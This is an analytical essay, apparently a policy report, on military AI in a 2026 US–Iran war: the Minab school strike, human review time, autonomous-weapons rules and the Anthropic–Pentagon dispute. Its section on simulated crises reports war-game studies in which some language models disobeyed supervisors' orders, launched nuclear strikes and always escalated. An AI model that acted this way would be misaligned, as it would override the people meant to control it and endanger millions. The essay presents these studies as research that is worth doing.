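The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In June senators tried to withhold the travel budget of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until he handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026), and in July lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Five months after the strike the Pentagon had still not accepted responsibility (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US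 strike*), and by 26 November it had not published its findings. Four days later, Iranian state media covered the first civil court hearing in Tehran, where bereaved families testified (PressTV, *‘They never came home’*, 2026), but the court has no practical way to make American officers give evidence.

### How long reviewers have

A single officer reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have at most 86 seconds for each. A hundred reviewers, each handling different targets, would have 2.4 hours per target if they worked around the clock, or 1.2 hours if they each worked a 12-hour shift. If every target needed an intelligence analyst, a weapons planner and a lawyer, and the hundred were split equally between those jobs, each specialist would have 24 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift.

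The officers who give final approval may have much less time per target. If five of them hold that authority and work 12 hours each, they have an average of 3.6 minutes for each target. Hiring more analysts doesn't give these officers more time, and a military can't simply extend the authority to more people, because it reserves the riskiest strikes for senior commanders.

The first day was unusual because planners had probably prepared most of its targets long before. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That works out to about 320 a day after the first day, which would give a lone reviewer working around the clock about four and a half minutes for each. But presumably more of the later targets were new, so there had been fewer earlier chances to catch a mistake.

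Extra time doesn't help reviewers who have the wrong information. Suppose five of the 1,000 targets are civilian buildings, and a reviewer with recent photographs recognises each one with probability 0.7. Two such reviewers judging independently would both miss 9% of them on average (0.3²). If both rely on the same outdated entries, they will probably miss all five, whether they have 86 seconds or 2.4 hours. In Minab, connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would probably have done more to protect the school than doubling the number of reviewers.

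Human review of AI-selected targets can be very short. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) quotes Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each man an AI system had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. They mainly checked that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that speed, one officer could review 1,000 names in under six hours. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants.

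Software can also be worse than people at recognising objects in images. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has probably improved since then, but better recognition might not have saved the school, because the error was in the record of what the building was for.

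Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. A military could, for example, require software to block any target whose images are more than six months old. It could also test its reviewers in exercises by adding a few known schools and clinics to the target list.

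### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for what people should keep as weapons become more autonomous. Governments have never agreed on a definition. Most definitions require that a person understands what the weapon is likely to do in the circumstances, can limit where and for how long it operates, can stop it, and is responsible for the result. An officer who approves a target in 86 seconds from a seven-year-old photograph has formal authority over the strike, but arguably not meaningful control.

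The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

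The directive is Pentagon policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of doing so. The directive's reviews don't cover what happened in Minab, because a system that recommends targets to a human officer isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition.

Hegseth is also trying to change who manages the weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to a memo of 30 November, it should start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating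 such a command requires legislation, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't pass any, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

That sentence suggests that Hegseth could build much of the command without Congress's approval. Congress could still stop him in other ways, because it controls the budget and the Senate must confirm a four-star commander. The plan also fits poorly with Forethought's advice on preventing coups, because it gives one headquarters responsibility for drones across all the services. The command's stated mission is mainly to build and supply unmanned systems, and the danger would be greater if it also commanded most of them in combat.

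International rules are further away. After a week of talks in Geneva, 128 states agreed on 21 November to start drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks require consensus, so any country can block a decision. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

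The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A ban without them would have some influence on other armies but wouldn't bind the countries building the most advanced weapons.

It would also be difficult to check compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that waits for a person's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and an owner could change a drone from one to the other with a software update after the inspectors leave.

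### Language models in simulated crises

A president in a crisis might one day ask a language model what to do, and several researchers have used war games to study how such models behave. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, although all-out attacks were rare. No model chose to give way to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

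*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu et al., 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 models. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which each of five models played all eight countries in an invented world. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models escalated over the 14 turns, although they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. The worst escalations were sudden and hard to predict.

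These experiments don't show that AI advisers would start wars. The models played leaders, whereas a real adviser has to persuade one. Neither a model nor a person loses anything by destroying an imaginary city in a war game, so the models' results need comparing with those of human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose.

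Even rare bad advice could matter if officials consult an AI model often. If the model wrongly recommends a serious escalation in 1% of consultations, and officials consult it 50 times during a crisis, there is a 39% chance that they get at least one such recommendation (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If they reject nine out of ten such recommendations, the chance that they act on at least one falls to about 5%. The lower figure holds only if they judge each recommendation separately, and tired officials who have already agreed with 30 good ones may not do so.

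False information from an AI may be more dangerous than an aggressive recommendation, because officials who would refuse to start a war on a machine's advice might start one in response to a reported attack that never happened. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that an intelligence analysis nearly led to war after its human author relied on false claims from an AI model. The account is second-hand, but it fits other evidence that people miss errors in fluent text.

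### Speed and the choice for war

Speed could take decisions about war away from elected leaders by leaving less time to consult them. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Unless Congress approves, he must withdraw them within 60 days, barring a short extension. In Iran, the American military had struck more than 1,000 targets before the report was due, and more than 13,000 weeks before the 60-day deadline. A later vote can stop further attacks, but much of what legislators might have wanted to prevent has already happened.

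The order to go to war still came from Trump, an elected leader, rather than from software, and presidents were starting wars without Congress long before AI. Speed mainly gave him an advantage over the legislature, which supports the view that rulers gain control while citizens lose it. Voters could respond in the midterm elections on 3 November, eight months after the first strikes. O'Connor reports that even Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's defeats.

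The president could lose control too if both sides automated their responses. Suppose two countries each answer an attack with a slightly larger one. If each response takes a day, the leaders have time to telephone each other, but if each takes a minute, five rounds are over before anyone has alerted them. Two hostile armies also have no shared authority that could impose a pause, as an exchange did in the flash crash.

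The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess a satellite warning of incoming American missiles, and he correctly judged it false. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement keeps formal authority with humans, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get accurate warnings or have time to question them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that the Pentagon's strategy for using AI to speed up commanders' decisions also includes integrating nuclear command systems.

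The opposite argument is that AI could give leaders tighter control over their forces than they have ever had. Rules of engagement are usually documents that thousands of officers interpret under pressure. Software could block a strike against a hospital, require a general's approval if more than ten civilians might die, and record each user's actions and when they took them. If a president changed the rules, every unit could be following the new ones within a minute. In the 1960s, President Johnson chose bombing targets in Vietnam at Tuesday lunches. A president couldn't do that for 320 targets a day, but could set limits and have staff check a sample.

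This argument is convincing about instrument control, but it has limits. A program that protects every school on its list would have allowed the strike on Minab, because the database didn't show a school there. Tighter control over subordinates also leaves them less room to refuse an unlawful order.

It is much less convincing about goal control. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether striking faster leads to victory. He thinks leaders have confused striking faster with winning. In July the American commander in the region reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping, and the president still lacked the result he wanted.

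Better records would give more control only to the people allowed to read them. If Maven kept a full log of 28 February, Pentagon investigators can see how the school in Minab became a target. Congress can't see that log until the Pentagon shares it, or until enough legislators agree to force its release by withholding funding that matters more to Hegseth than his travel budget.

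## Whether governments can overrule the firms they depend on

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, a risk to national security. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its model Claude for two purposes, and neither side gave way. A company setting limits on an army would be a striking example of private firms absorbing functions of the state. But if the state still prevails over such firms, the Pentagon should have been able to overrule Anthropic. So far it has managed to get rid of the company, but not to make it allow the two uses.

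### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement using mostly undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

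That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which his department buys AI. He met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed a company that the first would label too dangerous to use.

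Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though departments like the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began the following day, with Claude reportedly still part of Maven, the military's targeting system.

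Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memo in which an under secretary, Emil Michael, called Anthropic a "hostile" party that might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. One reason he gave was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

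### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law.

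In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck most of them down on 27 August. She found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the government no longer disputed this. She held that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

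The D.C. Circuit had meanwhile refused to suspend the second designation. In its April reasoning, quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require the company to have a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the free speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Judge Gregory Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when contract negotiations broke down.

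Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same dates. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in government calling them a danger, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Amodei refused the clause and criticised the government in that same statement, so the dates alone can't show whether Hegseth was punishing the refusal or the criticism. Michael's friendly email is harder to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage than with a government that wanted the clause and was using the designation to get it. That explanation differs slightly from both Lin's and the majority's.

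The judges disagreed less about the technology than the two rulings suggest. Lin was right that a delivered model stays as it is. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An AI supplier's power over an army comes mainly from the versions it hasn't delivered yet. If the supplier stops selling, the army's model will work as well as before but may be well behind rival armies' models within a year, whereas rifles stay useful for decades after their supplier stops selling.

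The unpredictability of AI models can't be a reason to exclude Anthropic in particular, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Yet the majority also feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

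Both rulings still stand. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026), but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

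### What the Pentagon won

The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude and still doesn't have it. It never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Instead it turned to another supplier, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and those alternatives mattered more than any statute. They kept D, the damage if the supplier withdraws, modest in the calculation a minister might make before crossing a supplier. With the same legal powers and no alternative to Claude, Hegseth would have had to accept the two bans or take control of the company.

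Switching suppliers took longer than planned. In early March the department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, which ran until around the start of September, but late that month Huamani was still describing the removal as unfinished. The lawsuits may explain some of the delay. The government also continued to seek Anthropic's newest work. By April, according to Lin's order, officials were discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos, and news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

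Neither theory explains this case very well. If Anthropic had absorbed a function of the state, it could not have lost the government as a customer so easily, and if the state had simply prevailed, it would have got the product it asked for. The government's power over Anthropic was mostly its ability to stop being a customer, plus a legal penalty that is still in dispute. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement instead of invoking a rarely used law. That would have removed Anthropic as a supplier just as effectively, but it would have done less to intimidate future suppliers.

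### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the refused purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was more about who gets to rule out a use than about any use the Pentagon had planned.

The government's case is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of vital software keeps control over lawful military uses. As a practical example, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's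 leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He justified the bans by saying that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

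The argument about weapons is technical, and the Pentagon could check it, since it already tests each new version of Claude before using it. If a later version proved reliable, Anthropic's objection would no longer apply. The argument about surveillance doesn't depend on how good the model is. American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. If 100 analysts could each read the records of 50 people a day, they would cover 5,000 people, and the agency would have to choose whom to look at. Software could cover the whole country under the same law. Anthropic is right that this changes what the law permits in practice, but neither a software company nor the executive branch, which would be doing the surveillance, has any particular claim to decide how much of it Americans should live with.

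The "all lawful uses" clause is only as strict as the law behind it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite, so by accepting the clause Anthropic would largely have let its customer set the limits. The remaining option is for Congress to put the two bans into a statute. The clause would then exclude the banned uses, and a rival supplier couldn't win the contract by offering looser terms.

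Congress is slow, however, and much of what it would be regulating is secret. It also can't be sure how the executive and the courts will later read its words. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the 2018 law is an example, because Congress's statements show that it had other threats in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the law, as the court now reads it, a potentially coercive tool for federal procurement. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and backed Anthropic in court, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, made a similar point, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Congress could deal with much of this by limiting the 2018 law to adversaries, as it did with a law it passed in 2010.

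### Starlink and Microsoft

Ukraine had far less choice of supplier than the Pentagon. In September 2022 it asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. Troops and drones reportedly lost their connections, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, cutting coverage was more serious than refusing to extend it, because Ukrainian commanders had planned around a service they already had.

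The Pentagon's 2023 Starlink contract made Ukraine depend less on Musk's personal judgement and more on Washington. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing the country for a minerals deal. Musk denied this.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, after a review, the company announced that it had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian reported that by then Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

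Israel had no more legal authority over Microsoft than Ukraine had over SpaceX, but Unit 8200 could move its data to a competitor within days, while no other company could have given Ukraine's army a comparable satellite network. Two cases don't prove a rule, and data storage is easier to replace than a satellite network in any war. Still, these cases and the Anthropic dispute suggest that a government's leverage over a company depends more on whether it can switch suppliers than on whether it can give the company orders.

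### A share in the supplier

A government could also try to control a supplier by owning part of it. Reuters has reported that OpenAI offered the US government an equity stake. How much control such a stake would bring depends on its terms, which differed widely in two 2025 deals. The US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, which gives the public some of the profit but very little control, because the government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the US government received a single "golden share" that pays no dividends but lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

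An ordinary stake might even weaken the government's control. Suppose a government owns 5% of an AI company worth $1 trillion. Its holding is worth $50 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost it $5 billion. The finance ministry would have a reason to oppose the rule and to steer public contracts towards the company, neglecting the second supplier that would give the government leverage. Owning shares makes more sense as a way to spread the profits from AI than to decide what an AI system may do.

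### Powers that states took back

Governments have taken back some of the large powers they once gave to private firms. Britain let the East India Company, a trading firm, govern much of India. The company collected the taxes of Bengal from 1765, and by the early 1800s its army was about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, set up a Board of Control in 1784 to supervise it, and ended its trading business in 1833. But the company was still governing in 1857, when a mutiny among its Indian soldiers grew into a widespread rebellion. The next year Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown, 93 years after it had gained the taxes of Bengal.

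The British government replaced the East India Company largely with the company's own officials and soldiers, who now worked for the Crown. The minister who headed the Board of Control, which had supervised the company for seventy-four years, became the first secretary of state for India. Because of that supervision, the government already had people who knew how the company ran India and could take over without starting from nothing.

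The American government recovered control of paper money faster. After the charter of the Second Bank of the United States expired in 1836, state-chartered banks issued most notes. By 1860 about 1,500 of these banks were issuing notes in thousands of designs, and shopkeepers used printed guides to work out what a distant bank's notes were worth. During the Civil War the government needed buyers for its bonds, so in 1863 Congress created national banks, which had to hold federal bonds as backing for a uniform currency. Too few state banks converted, so in March 1865 Congress imposed a 10% tax on banks that paid out state notes. A bank that lent $1,000 in such notes at 7% would earn $70 in a year and owe $100 in tax. State notes in circulation fell from roughly $143 million in 1865 to $4 million two years later.

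The delay was 29 years, and the replacement notes had already circulated for more than a year when the tax came. But private banks issued the new notes too, so the government had regained control of the rules for issuing notes while leaving the work to private firms. Many state banks survived by offering cheque accounts, which the tax didn't apply to.

Privateering lasted much longer. For centuries governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels and keep most of the proceeds. This gave a country with a small navy a cheap second fleet, and the United States licensed about 500 such ships in the War of 1812. Seven powers abolished the practice in the Declaration of Paris in 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, and most other countries soon joined them. By then, privateers had not played a large part in a war for about 40 years. Britain, which had the most merchant ships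 to lose, agreed in exchange to respect neutral countries' trade in wartime. Permanent navies replaced privateers, with steam warships that few private owners could match.

The United States refused to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering, because its navy was still small. It had given up privateers in practice by 1898, when it fought Spain with a modern fleet. In this case, at least, a state gave up its private suppliers only once it no longer needed them.

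War or rebellion prompted all three recoveries, but in each case the state had already begun building a substitute. These cases were also chosen because the state regained its power. Chicago, by contrast, leased its parking meters to private investors in 2008 for $1.15 billion. It has to compensate them when it takes metered spaces out of use, so even closing a street for repairs can cost it money. The lease binds the city until 2083, even if the city council regrets the deal.

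### What a government needs to take a decision back

A government that wants to take back a power first needs the legal right to do so, which Chicago gave away in a long lease. With AI, contracts without exit terms are probably a greater danger than long leases. An agency with no right to its own instructions, test results and records of past decisions can legally end its contract but will have nothing to give the next supplier.

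The government also needs a replacement that works, and testing one takes longer than signing the contract. Suppose a department uses a model for 400 tasks, and one team needs two weeks to adapt and test a new model for each, which makes 800 weeks of work. To finish within 180 days, the department would need about 31 teams, each with people who understand both the task and the software. With ten teams, it would take more than a year and a half. If the department had already been running a second model on a tenth of its cases, it would have found many of the problems before it had to switch.

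Those teams depend on in-house expertise, which governments seem most likely to neglect because a good supplier makes its customer's own experts look unnecessary. Britain had a board supervising the East India Company long before it intended to take over. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI, by contrast, was badly short of staff in early 2026. An agency without experts can still change suppliers, but it has to rely on the new supplier's assurance that the change has worked.

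The fourth condition is political will, and here the Anthropic dispute may be misleading. The Pentagon found out how much it depended on Claude because Anthropic refused it something. A supplier that agrees to everything gives ministers no reason to look for an alternative, so their dependence can grow for years, and that supplier may become the hardest to replace. In India and the American Civil War, political will formed only after a disaster, and complaints about many small errors in a benefits system rarely create it.

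The United States currently meets these conditions fairly well, at least for today's models. Its weak points are its limited skill and its assumption that some other leading company will always agree. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If their employers had also refused the two uses, the Pentagon would have had to compel a company, build its own model or give way. Compulsion would work poorly, because the government would rely on unwilling engineers to train a model it can't fully check.

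### Countries without leading AI firms

Most governments buy AI from foreign companies, which they can't force to supply the next model and have little power to threaten. Anthropic told the court that the American measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and it still refused. A country with a $20 million contract can't impose a comparable penalty. If ten such countries bought together, their contract would be as large as the Pentagon's was, and the company would at least agree to meet them.

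Governments can protect themselves better by keeping a model that no supplier can withdraw. They can download one with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the trained system, and run it on their own computers. They would need chips and skilled staff, and the model would gradually fall behind newer ones. This hardly matters for many public tasks. A model that correctly sorts letters about housing benefit this year will still do so in three years, unless the rules change. But in cyber defence, where attackers have the newest tools, a three-year-old model could be close to useless. A small country might therefore keep firm control of most of its administration while depending heavily on foreign suppliers for its security.

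In October 2025, months after its prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. Office software is much easier to replace than a leading AI model, but the court found a substitute outside the United States, which had imposed sanctions on it.

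### When the state wins

The British state prevailed completely over the East India Company, but Indians gained no vote when rule passed from the company's directors to the queen. Similarly, a Pentagon that can overrule its suppliers has more political control, but Americans don't necessarily have more control over the Pentagon. Anthropic lost its contract for defending a term that banned the mass surveillance of Americans. A supplier that can refuse a government's demands is a little like a soldier who can refuse an order. If the government replaces that supplier with one that always agrees, rulers gain power that citizens may not want them to have.

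A company's terms of service are still a weak protection. Nobody elected Amodei, his successor could think differently, and Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions at the Pentagon's request. Microsoft enforced its ban on mass surveillance only after journalists reported what its customer was doing. The two bans would be more likely to last in a statute, because neither the next defence secretary nor the next chief executive could drop them alone.
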